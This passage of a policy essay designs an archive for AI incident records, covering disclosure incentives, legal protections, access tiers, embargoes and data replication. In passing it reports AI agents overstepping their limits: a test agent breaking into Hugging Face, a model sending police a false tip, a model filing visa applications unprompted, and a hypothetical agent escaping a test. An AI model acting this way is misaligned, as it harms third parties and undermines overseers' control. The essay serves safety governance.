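| All deposit everything, at $2 million a report | 40 | $12 million | $20 million | −$8 million |
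| All deposit everything, at $0.5 million on average | 40 | $12 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| One deposits its two cheapest reports, the others everything | 40 | $12 million | $0.2 million | $11.8 million for the one |
| All deposit only their two cheapest reports | 8 | $2.4 million | $0.2 million | $2.2 million |

A developer gains $4.8 million by withholding eight reports, whatever the others do. If all five withhold, each is $4.8 million worse off than if all had been honest. The real result would probably be worse, because the reports that are cheapest to disclose are likely to be the least informative.

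Someone therefore has to check whether the deposits are complete. If the penalty for withholding is a year without access, which would cost an honest participant $7 million, the chance of getting caught must be above 69% to deter withholding. If the penalty is two years, the chance must be above 34%. Either detection rate would be hard to achieve, because the archive would have to estimate how many incidents it had never heard about.

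A strict rule can also drive away a developer that has one very damaging incident to report. If one of its ten reports would cost it $10 million and the other nine $0.5 million each, full disclosure costs $14.5 million and the developer does better to leave. The archive would then lose all ten reports. It might do better to offer stronger protection for the most damaging report than to insist on equal treatment.

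The model leaves out the public, who benefit when developers avoid repeating failures. At $2 million a report, the exchange is a bad deal for the five companies but might be a good one for everyone else. Some of the developers' costs are also not losses to society, because someone else receives the money. For example, if a report leads to a $1 million award to someone the AI system harmed, a safe harbour that blocked the award would encourage deposits at the victim's expense.

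### Reciprocity

Economists have studied almost the same problem in computer security. In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to form information sharing and analysis centers, where companies exchange details of attacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models a company's decision to take part. In the model, sharing lets each company reach the same level of security for less money, but without further incentives each refuses to share and tries to free-ride on the others' spending. This result supports giving access to the archive only to developers that deposit data.

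Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing is more valuable when companies sell close substitutes, and it encourages them to invest more in security. This is promising for AI, where customers can switch between similar models fairly easily. However, the result is theoretical, and most security information concerns outside attackers. Developers may be less willing to report what their own models did.

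ProMarket mentions plans for an AI version of these centers, and those plans also focus on security threats. Such a center could build trust between companies, which could later help an incident archive, but it would not by itself get them to submit the more embarrassing reports.

Reciprocity works best when participants have similar amounts to share, and developers may not. Suppose that there are still 50 incidents a year, but one large developer has 30 and the other four have five each. The large developer would save $6 million by reading the others' 20 reports but pay $15 million to disclose its own at $0.5 million each, so it would stay out. The smaller ones would each gain $11 million if it joined. Reciprocity therefore does least to attract the developer with the most to report. The Soviet and American governments also contributed unusually large shares of the IGY's data, but they lost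 little by giving away a reading, and their scientists could point to the data they received in exchange.

A rule that counts reports can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. If access requires ten reports, for example, a developer that finds an eleventh incident has to disclose it and gets nothing more to read in return. Developers will have their own reasons to look for failures, but the archive should avoid giving them a reason to look less carefully.

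### Confidentiality and limited immunity

After the 1974 crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for pilots to report safety problems. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. It has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years.

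A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report with a detachable strip showing their name. NASA's analysts review the report, call the reporter for more detail if needed, and return the strip with a date stamp as proof of filing. They then remove identifying details and can publish the account in a public, searchable database. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity through the programme. Confidentiality does not cover accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on to the responsible authorities.

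The legal protection has two parts. The FAA may not use a report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will waive the penalty, though not the finding that a violation occurred, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation within the previous five years; and
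- the person can show that they filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it.

Several of these rules would suit AI. Most incidents in which a model acts without instructions are inadvertent on the developer's part. The ten-day limit is especially useful because it can start when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. A deadline that ran only from the event would have passed before the company knew about the tip, and the company would have had no incentive to report it.

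The five-year condition would work badly for AI developers. An ordinary pilot may commit one reportable violation in several years, but a developer with ten incidents a year could use up its protection in the first month. An AI version of the condition could instead withdraw protection when a developer repeats a failure it had promised to fix.

Anonymity is the greater difficulty. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, and a report about a misread altitude could come from almost any of them. With five developers, a reader who knows that a model filed visa applications can easily work out whose it was. An AI archive could hide the source of routine reports, such as an agent that deleted the wrong test file. For serious reports, it would have to assume that readers can identify the source, so it would depend more on legal protection than on secrecy.

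NASA's system also takes reports from individuals, whereas the AI archive would mostly need them from companies. A closer parallel is the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which began in 2007. Competing airlines contribute flight data and safety reports to it, and MITRE, a nonprofit, combines them so that each airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry without seeing a named rival's records. This supports Lehane's airline precedent, but besides agreeing to talk, the airlines accepted a neutral intermediary and strict limits on use.

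NASA warns that the reports in its Aviation Safety Reporting System cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. Offering immunity to those who report increases this bias, since people who fear punishment have the most to gain from filing. An AI incident archive that offered developers immunity could still reveal a new kind of failure, but a developer with many reports might only be more candid than its competitors.

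### Protection by statute

In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Their guidance did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and companies remained uncertain. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a threat with the government or one another. Sharing under the act also does not forfeit trade secret protection.

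The protection covers only lawsuits over the sharing, so a customer can still sue over the breach itself. An equivalent act for AI incidents would therefore remove developers' fear that depositing is illegal, but only some of their fear about what a deposit reveals.

The act has also become unreliable. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. It is due to expire again on 11 December 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

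This uncertainty offers a rough test of how much the law matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in the amount of sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Companies that already trust one another may keep sharing during a lapse, perhaps because they expect Congress to restore the protection. An AI archive would have no history of trust, so it would need legal certainty more than they do.

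Legal protection does not guarantee participation either. The act was in force from 2020 to 2022, but the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% over that period, largely because a major federal contributor had stopped sharing them.

It is unclear how much of an AI incident the act would cover. Daniel thinks its definitions could arguably extend to much of what AI requires, though he favours an update. A Just Security article says the act does not cover current AI risks and supports a separate bill. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the Senate, with matching sponsors in the House. This bill would exempt good-faith exchanges about six kinds of AI security risk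 from antitrust law, including the risk that a system substantially weakens its operator's ability to monitor or control it.

To qualify for the bill's exemption, a company must prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the exchange served another purpose. Recipients must use the information for AI security and have internal controls on other uses. The exemption does not cover exchanges of prices or costs. It would probably cover the Hugging Face breach, but it might not cover the visa applications and almost certainly would not cover an unlawful hiring tool. An archive would have to sort its reports by legal category or accept that the law protected only some of them.

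Google supports the bill, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said in a statement from Senator Schiff's office (2026) that with legal protection, companies "lose the excuse for staying silent". Removing that excuse may be the bill's main benefit to an archive. Developers would still have other reasons to withhold data, since the bill doesn't protect them from claims by people harmed in an incident, but they could no longer present those reasons as antitrust concerns.

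The antitrust exemption's prospects are uncertain. Claims Journal reported on 15 September, citing one unnamed person, that the proposal had become part of the defence bill. It also reported that no AI legislation was likely to pass by the end of the year. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, which leaves it unclear whether the exemption was still in the bill.

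### Compulsion

A government could require deposits. It would not have to persuade the large developer with 30 incidents, and no company would suffer for being the only one to disclose. Reporting laws in California, New York and the EU already do part of this, though the reports go to officials and not to competitors.

To deter a developer from withholding a report, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to be larger than the cost of disclosure. At the invented cost of $2 million a report, New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first failure to report would be too small even if detection were certain. The $3 million maximum for later failures would be enough only if the chance of detection were above two thirds. Bad publicity would add to the penalty, but a developer that was never caught would avoid that too.

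In *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2016) model a regulator that audits companies and punishes those that failed to report a breach. The audit cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Even with optimistic assumptions about the benefits of reporting, they find it difficult to set a penalty that leaves society better off. An AI regulator that found an unreported incident in a developer's old transcripts would face the same uncertainty. A penalty heavy enough to deter concealment would also punish developers that had never noticed the incident.

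Compulsion is also a poor way to get detail. If a law requires a developer to state the cause of an incident, a lawyer can still write a statement that is accurate but nearly useless. The four remedies therefore address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Gives developers a reason to deposit without new laws | Attracts those with few incidents more than those with many, and needs a check on completeness |
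| Confidentiality with limited immunity | Encourages early and candid accounts | Difficult to hide the source when there are few developers |
| Statutory protection | Binds courts and private plaintiffs | Slow to pass, liable to lapse, and may cover only some incidents |
| Compulsion | Reaches developers that would not volunteer | Produces short, defensive reports, and cannot easily tell concealment from ignorance |

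The most promising combination is probably to require developers to file a brief notice of every serious incident and to use the other remedies to obtain the full record. The archive could then check deposits against the notices. Reciprocal access would give developers a reason to send more, and a safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of doing so. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours fits this approach, because nobody yet knows how much protection developers need. The protection should keep the report from being used as evidence but leave victims free to prove their case from other records. American law has a similar rule for plane crashes. Plaintiffs cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in a suit for damages, but they can use its factual findings.

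### The employees who send the records

Even if a company has agreed to deposit, the work falls to employees who know what happened and must decide what to tell outsiders. This can be risky for them, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information.

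The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told only that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

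OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say which information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether they broke a reasonable rule or the company punished them for being too open.

The dismissals may affect other employees whoever is right. The researchers fear that the company's communications about them have discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who hears that colleagues lost their jobs after contact with an outside evaluator may send an archive as little as possible, whatever the company's official policy. NASA's system protects the individual who files a report, but an agreement between companies and an archive would not automatically protect individual employees.

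A deposit agreement should state in writing what employees may send, who approves it and how quickly, and it should bar the company from punishing anyone who follows the procedure. This would also protect the company, which could still discipline an employee who sent out a customer's data or the design of an unreleased model. The same procedure should cover later corrections, because engineers may not volunteer them if they have to argue with the legal department before each new message to the archive.

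## Writing the exchange rule: who sees what, and when

The World Data Centers could offer every record to every scientist because ICSU's principles barred confidential data and countries kept sensitive measurements out of the exchange. An AI archive with the same ban would receive little beyond what developers already publish. The transcript of an agent breaking into a company's computers is useful to other developers largely because it shows how the agent got in, which a criminal would also want to know.

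An AI archive therefore has to hold some confidential material, and it needs a rule on who can read each part of a record and how long the confidential parts stay closed.

### What release would do

| Content | Harm from release | What the archive can still share | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack methods | Others can repeat the attack before its targets fix the flaw | The type of flaw, its severity and the safeguard that failed | Usually when most users have installed a fix |
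| Biological or chemical hazards | A reader could follow the steps to make a weapon | The score, the test conditions and a comparison with human experts | Perhaps never |
| Unpublished test questions | Developers can train on them, which inflates later scores | The topic, the number of questions and the grading method | When the tester retires the test |
| Personal data | Customers or bystanders face fraud or embarrassment | Everything else, once the depositor has removed identifying details | Usually not within the person's lifetime |
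| Trade secrets | Competitors can copy work they did not pay for | The failure and its cause, without the design details | When the design is public or obsolete |

Leaked questions can greatly inflate a test score. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 private questions, and 30 of the 100 then leak into its training data. If it now answers all 30 correctly and still solves 40% of the other 70, its score rises from 40 to 58 although its ability has not changed.

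Biological and chemical tests of AI systems are harder to share than other tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that cooperation on such tests could leak national security information to partners. It sees more promise in shared protocols and in methods for verifying facts about AI systems. A developer could similarly describe how it ran a biological test without depositing anything that would help someone grow a virus.

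One record can contain several of these kinds of content, so the archive should restrict individual fields. Closing a whole record to protect one paragraph would also withhold content that could be shared.

### Four ways to control access

An archive might receive a record of an agent that escaped from a test through an unfixed flaw in a widely used program. Publishing the full record immediately would let other developers who use the program protect themselves, but it would also reveal the flaw to attackers.

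An embargo of, say, 90 days gives the program's maker time to fix it, but other developers stay exposed in the meantime without knowing it. Embargoes also suit only dangers that fade. Instructions for making a nerve agent would be about as harmful in ten years as they are now.

With access tiers, the archive could give the details to the program's maker and the affected developers now, and to everyone else later. But someone would have to decide who belongs in each tier, and each additional reader could leak the details.

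Sharing only summaries is the safest option but the least useful. METR needed transcripts to correct the first explanation of the Hugging Face breach, and a summary would have repeated the mistake. The best rule probably combines tiered access with embargoes, and uses summaries only for the few fields that can never be released.

Computer security teams already have a common set of labels for tiers, the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender marks information with one of these:

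- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets recipients share within their own organisation, with people who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also lets them share with their organisation's clients who need to know.
- TLP:GREEN lets them share within their wider professional community, but not publicly.
- TLP:CLEAR lets them share with anyone. The October 2026 incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA carries this label.

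An archive could adopt the labels easily, since security staff already know them. It would need to avoid plain TLP:AMBER, because a large AI developer can have millions of clients. The protocol also relies on trust, lets the sender choose the label and sets no end date, so a report marked TLP:RED stays that way until the sender changes the label. The archive would have to add its own time limits and a way to challenge a label.

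### The Bermuda Principles

The best-known rule for rapid release comes from the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, which ran from 1990 to 2003. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda and endorsed principles for sharing data before publication. The principles called on large centers to post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters on their own websites, "preferably daily", and to send finished sequences to public databases immediately. People often describe the principles as requiring release within 24 hours, but *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) shows that they were looser.

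Until then, American policy had allowed six months before release, partly so that scientists could check their data and get some advantage from their work. Daily release helped laboratories avoid duplicating one another's sequencing. It also made genes of unknown function harder to patent, because an applicant cannot claim something already public as new.

Critics worried most about quality. Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist, boycotted the meeting and argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to tell whether its machine was running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams accepted that some centers might release data nightly but objected to applying the rule to everyone. Supporters replied that the daily data were only a preliminary release. The Sanger Centre in England marked its data as incomplete and possibly wrong and submitted the finished version separately.

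The principles had no legal force, but the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. The Trust made the principles a condition of its grants. The softer American condition was release "as rapidly as possible". From 1997 a center could also reserve only about three times as much of the genome as it had released in the previous year, so a center that withheld data lost its claim to future work. To stay in the project, Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to existing or planned data policies that conflicted with the principles.

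The rule changed how biologists worked. One participant recalled that almost every cell biologist he knew started the morning by looking at the latest entries. It is harder to tell how much daily release sped up the sequencing, because the machines were improving at the same time.

AI developers pay for most of their own testing, so no funder could impose such a rule on them. The argument about patents favored publishing gene sequences because that kept them available to everyone, but there is a case for withholding some AI records, such as attack methods, because publishing them can do irreversible harm. An archive could still copy the separation of preliminary from finished data, which would let a developer report an incident early without vouching for every detail. It could also tie privileges to past deposits, as the genome project did with its reservations.

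### GISAID

GISAID, a database of virus sequences that began with influenza, took nearly the opposite approach. According to *Data, disease and diplomacy*, its founders doubted that laboratories would share enough through archives with anonymous access. A laboratory in a poor country might upload a sequence and then see a richer laboratory publish the analysis first.

Users of GISAID, the influenza database, register under their own names and accept an access agreement. They must credit the laboratories that supplied the data and make their best efforts to collaborate with them. They may not include the sequences in a patent application or share them with unregistered colleagues.

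The approach attracted a lot of data. By GISAID's own count, the average country had shared 90% of its COVID-19 virus sequences only through GISAID as of January 2026. An independent comparison from 2022, *Efficient compression of SARS-CoV-2 genome data using Nucleotide Archival Format*, found that GISAID held about twice as much data as the open databases. GISAID's conditions probably helped, though some laboratories may have chosen it because everyone else was using it. *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* points out that unrestricted databases only work for public health if laboratories are comfortable uploading to them.

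Users were less happy than depositors. *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* (Van Noorden, 2021) reported that hundreds of scientists wanted more open sharing, partly because the ban on redistributing data was slowing research into new variants. A dozen scientists interviewed for Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* described an opaque process for getting access, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters.

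In March 2023 GISAID suspended a group of researchers after complaints about how they had used data from China's disease control agency (GISAID, 2023). The Hindu reported that one of the researchers said the next day that GISAID had restored their access after they showed proof that they had tried to collaborate with the Chinese team. GISAID had suspended them before examining this evidence.

A more damaging dispute began on 1 October 2025, when GISAID ended a data feed that Nextstrain had relied on since early 2020. Nextstrain is a free service that tracks how viruses evolve. *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (Bedford and Neher, 2025) reports that GISAID said its resources were limited and too few people were downloading a related data package. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself. The Nextstrain team did not think this would work, because it changes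 the software continually and wants to keep its analyses separate from other people's.

GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) defends ending the feeds of four unnamed users, all of whom kept their ordinary access. One had let people without accounts see the data, and GISAID (2026) traced the leak through distinctive marks it had added to that user's feed. Another had promised a dashboard with only combined figures, but it let people download details of more than 17 million viruses. If GISAID's descriptions are accurate, both users broke their agreements.

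The fourth case, which matches Nextstrain's, is weaker. GISAID's main reason was again low downloads, which isn't misconduct. In an earlier exchange GISAID had also accused Nextstrain of breaking its terms, and Nextstrain (2025) called much of that account a misrepresentation. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because GISAID investigates complaints itself and its Compliance Board handled the one appeal it describes. Think Global Health argues that countries cannot build a shared system around an unaccountable organisation that can restrict access on its own. This seems right even if GISAID had good reasons in some of the four cases.

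For AI records, GISAID's experience suggests that registration and conditions of use can attract deposits that a fully open archive would not get. It also suggests that the body that runs the archive should not make the final decision on who loses access.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had disclosed the findings in stages, starting with the US government. On 2 December federal agencies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting systems in use, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

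Anthropic was much more open in July, when it published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. This was probably because the July findings did not affect any system in use, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains.

The December statement said that the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. It also said that both companies would switch their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. Other organisations, such as banks, could start the same switch without knowing how the attack works.

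But neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that this left people relying on scraps of information. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised assuming that the two main kinds of web encryption were affected, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems.

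Naming the algorithms would have helped engineers decide what to replace first, but it would also have told attackers where to look. The decision not to name them is hard to judge from outside. The statement's more obvious omission is a date or condition for publishing the methods. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may well find them too, and secrecy will then give less and less protection.

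### A sample rule

An archive could start with these nine clauses:

1. The archive lists every record in a public catalogue within seven days of deposit. Each entry names the depositor, describes the event or test in general terms, and gives the reason for closing each field and the date on which it will open. If other organisations need to act, the entry includes instructions. The archive may leave out the depositor's name for routine incidents.
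2. Every field is open unless the depositor shows that it contains an attack method, a biological or chemical hazard, a test question still in use or a trade secret. Embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit are not grounds for closing a field. Depositors remove personal data before sending the record.
3. Closed fields belong to one of two tiers. The registered tier is for depositing developers, independent researchers and public institutes in any participating country. The restricted tier is for named people who can help to repair or investigate the problem. They may not work for a competitor of the depositor if the field contains trade secrets or test questions.
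4. Attack methods start in the restricted tier, move to the registered tier when a fix is available, and open to everyone 30 days later. They open 180 days after deposit at the latest.
5. Test questions open when the tester retires them, and trade secrets when the developer makes them public. Both open after two years at the latest.
6. Biological and chemical hazards stay in the restricted tier without an opening date. The panel reviews them every two years.
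7. A depositor may ask for 180 more days if most users have not yet been able to install a fix, if a test is still in use, if a trade secret still protects a current product, or if the law forbids release. After four extensions, any further one needs a unanimous panel.
8. A panel of five decides requests and disputes within 30 days and publishes its reasons. Depositors choose two members, independent researchers choose two, and those four choose the chair. A field stays closed while the panel considers it.
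9. The archive gives a user written reasons and 14 days' notice before ending access. It may suspend an account immediately to stop a leak, but the user can appeal to the panel.

The two-year limit comes from the later rules of the World Data Centers, which let depositors keep privileged use of their data for that long. The other periods are guesses that the archive would have to adjust with experience. Attack methods need the most care, because software makers differ greatly in how quickly they fix flaws.

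### Two records under the rule

If OpenAI had deposited its record of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, the day it disclosed its role, the catalogue entry would have appeared by 28 July. The setting of the test, the harm and the times when OpenAI noticed and responded would have been open. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach. The second clause would have barred OpenAI from closing the timeline to avoid embarrassment.

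Hugging Face's engineers would have seen the attack steps immediately in the restricted tier. If they had fixed the flaws on 10 August, registered users could have read the steps that day and everyone else on 9 September. Without a fix or an extension, the steps would have opened on 17 January 2027. Details of OpenAI's monitoring software might have counted as trade secrets and stayed closed until July 2028, though independent investigators could still have read the full transcripts.

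Suppose a developer deposits an evaluation result on 1 March 2027. The developer tested a public model on 100 unpublished questions about handling dangerous viruses. The model answered 62 correctly with its safeguards off and 3 with them on, while human experts averaged 45. The scores, model version, number of attempts and grading method are open, so anyone can see that the model has a worrying ability and that the safeguards mostly block it.

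The questions stay closed until the developer retires them, or until 1 March 2029 if it gets no extension. The model's answers have no opening date because they may contain usable instructions. Any question that reveals a dangerous step stays closed with them.

The case would be harder if the model had answered 60 questions with its safeguards on, because publishing that score would show would-be attackers which product to use. The developer could reasonably argue that the score was itself a hazard. The catalogue would then list a biological result as closed, and the panel would have to release the score once the developer had repaired the safeguards.

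### Whether temporary secrecy stays temporary

Any system of tiers could become permanent secrecy. A depositor nearly always gains by keeping a field closed. Panel members would tend to approve extensions, because they would be blamed if a release helped an attacker but not if other developers never learned a lesson. American rules on classified documents show how exceptions accumulate. A 2009 executive order made declassification automatic after 25 years but let agencies exempt nine kinds of information.

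Opening dates alone would not solve this. If depositors always asked for another 180 days and the panel approved 90% of requests, 35% of the fields would still be closed after ten rounds, or about five years. If the panel approved half of the requests, only 0.1% would still be closed. The sample rule therefore requires a unanimous vote after the fourth extension.

A restricted field with a release date opens on that date by default, and a depositor who wants to keep it closed has to explain why the danger remains. If there is no date, a researcher who wants the field opened has to argue for it without knowing what it contains.

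A public catalogue adds some pressure to keep fields open. If one developer closed 60% of its fields as trade secrets and its competitors closed 10%, anyone could see the difference and ask about it. The genome project's centers applied similar pressure by comparing how much sequence each had promised with how much it had released. One participant called this "punishment by public humiliation" in an interview that Maxson Jones and colleagues quote. Such pressure may work less well on companies than on scientists who meet every year and depend on the same funders.

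These safeguards do little for information about biological and chemical hazards, which could stay closed forever. That seems acceptable if the category stays small, and the catalogue would show whether it was growing. The greater risk may be that developers deposit less because the dates are firm. The two-year limit on trade secrets is most likely to have this effect, since a developer may still be using the same monitoring software when the limit expires. The archive could reduce the problem by letting developers describe such software in general terms, as long as investigators can see the original.

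## Placing, funding and protecting the copies

Under the sample access rule, a trade secret can stay closed for two years and a biological hazard for much longer. Someone has to keep those fields safe until they open, and keep the open fields for as long as readers might want them. The IGY's planners meant to protect their data by giving several centers a full set. How well that works depends on how many copies there are, whether anyone replaces a lost copy, and whether a single event could destroy them all.

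### What extra copies buy

For illustration, suppose an archive has a 1% chance each year of losing everything to fire, bankruptcy, hackers or a government order. Its chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so its chance of being lost in that time is 39.5%.

Suppose there are three nodes, separately managed archives that each hold a full copy, and that their risks are independent. If nobody replaces a lost copy, the chance that all three disappear within 50 years is 0.395³, or 6.2%. If the surviving nodes restore a lost copy within the year, the records disappear only when all three nodes fail in the same year. The chance of that is one in a million each year, or about 0.005% over 50 years.

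| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy within 50 years |
|---|---|
| One copy | 39.5% |
| Three copies, never replaced | 6.2% |
| Three copies, checked and restored every ten years | 0.4% |
| Three copies, restored within the year | 0.005% |
| The same, plus a shared cause with a 0.1% yearly chance of destroying all three | 4.9% |

The nodes can restore a lost copy only if they notice it is gone. Files can decay on a disk for years before anyone opens them, so the nodes need to compare their holdings regularly. Checking once a decade instead of once a year makes total loss nearly 90 times as likely.

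In the last row, a shared cause that strikes once in a thousand years on average accounts for almost all the remaining risk, and adding copies barely reduces the total. With two nodes the total risk would be about 5.4%, and with ten it would still be 4.9%. Halving the shared risk would cut the total to 2.5%.

The nodes therefore have to differ in anything that could make them all fail at once. They should be in different legal systems, because a court or ministry can close every archive in its own country, as happened to the many Polar Year copies in St Petersburg. Each should have its own main funder. They should run different software, so that one flaw does not let an attacker into all of them, and have separate managers, so that no single employee can erase everything.

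### How the World Data Centers stopped copying

The International Council for Science (ICSU)'s *Rules for Opening and Closing World Data Centers* similarly recommends more than one center in each discipline, partly to guard against catastrophic loss, and suggests from experience that about three are enough. A host that closed a center had to tell ICSU's panel what would happen to the data, but the rules did not say who would pay to move them.

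Routine copying between the centers stopped being the general practice anyway. The International Council for Science's *The Modern WDC System* gives three reasons:

- Spacecraft produced data sets so large that copying them would have cost far more than the centers could afford.
- The scientists whose instruments had collected the data often had the right to use them first.
- It was often more practical to keep a large data set at the scientists' own institution.

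The council conceded that the cost of copying "outweighed concerns about possible catastrophic loss". Copying continued in a few disciplines where it was well established and not too burdensome. For much of the rest, the centers worked in what the council called "referral mode", keeping information about data sets held elsewhere. They also produced joint catalogues. The American and Soviet centers published one for geomagnetism in 1982, and its 1985 replacement also covered the centers in Western Europe and Asia.

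A catalogue helps researchers find data, but if the only copy is destroyed, the catalogue can only show what used to exist. In the invented example, keeping one copy instead of three raises the risk of losing the data from 0.005% to 39.5%. If the nodes share a cause of failure, the risk rises from 4.9% to 39.5%.

By 2008 there were 51 centers in 12 countries, which Clark and colleagues call a "loose federation". Most hosts gave their centers no direct funding and ran them alongside their normal work. A task team formed in 2000 had recommended turning the centers into a modern global network, but little came of it. Some copying resumed over the internet. The center for solar-terrestrial physics in Boulder, Colorado, set up mirror sites with centers in China, Russia, Australia, Japan and India. The IGY data, which the centers had copied from the start, were still available after 50 years.

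ICSU decided in 2008 to replace the centers with the World Data System, a federation of certified archives. ICSU World Data System's *Certification of World Data System Facilities and Components* (2010) requires each member to have adequate funding and staff, and a plan for what happens if its host loses interest. The organization was to review each accreditation every three to five years. No criterion requires a second copy in another institution.

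Certification is meant to make each archive less likely to fail. It is worthwhile, but it reduces the risk of losing data less than duplication does. If certification cut an archive's yearly risk of loss from 1% to 0.2%, a single archive would still have a 9.5% chance of loss within 50 years. An AI archive could use both by certifying its nodes and requiring each to hold a full copy of the open records.

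### The DNA databases

Archives of DNA sequences have continued to copy one another through the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC), which joins GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive in England and the DNA Data Bank of Japan. A laboratory submits a sequence to one of the three and receives a permanent number for it. The databases exchange new data daily, according to *GenBase*, and each distributes the whole collection.

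*DDBJ update in 2025* (Ara, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80.7% of the annotated sequences came from GenBank, 15.8% from the European archive and 3.5% from the Japanese database. If GenBank closed, researchers could still get its sequences from the archives in England or Japan.

The collaboration meets most of the conditions for independence. *National biodiversity data infrastructures* notes that national and European public funders pay for it. The members also run their own systems. Kodama, O'Cathail and colleagues (2026) explain in *The INSDC specifications* that the members agree on the minimum a record must contain and that each decides how to implement it. The resulting differences between members have sometimes confused users.

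The three databases worked together under an informal agreement for decades and signed a formal one only in 2023, partly so that they could admit new members. Informal agreements are easier for public institutes that share open data. An AI archive would hold companies' confidential records, so it would need a written agreement before the first deposit.

The copying continues despite the scale of the data, which *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2025* (Yuan, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) calls a "central challenge". The Japanese database alone had released 20.6 petabytes of raw sequencing data by August 2025. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, or roughly a thousand ordinary hard drives.

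The Japanese center treats personal genomes differently. It exchanges some descriptions of them with its partners, but researchers who want the genomes themselves have to apply to a committee. Japanese security rules forbid using commercial cloud services for this work, so the center rents out isolated computers. An AI archive could handle its restricted fields similarly, keeping the catalogue at every node and their contents at only some.

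### Two scares in 2025

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number, so a software maker, a security firm and a hospital can tell they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE runs it under a contract with the American cybersecurity agency CISA. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would lapse the next day. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but nobody would add new entries (*Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database*, 2025).

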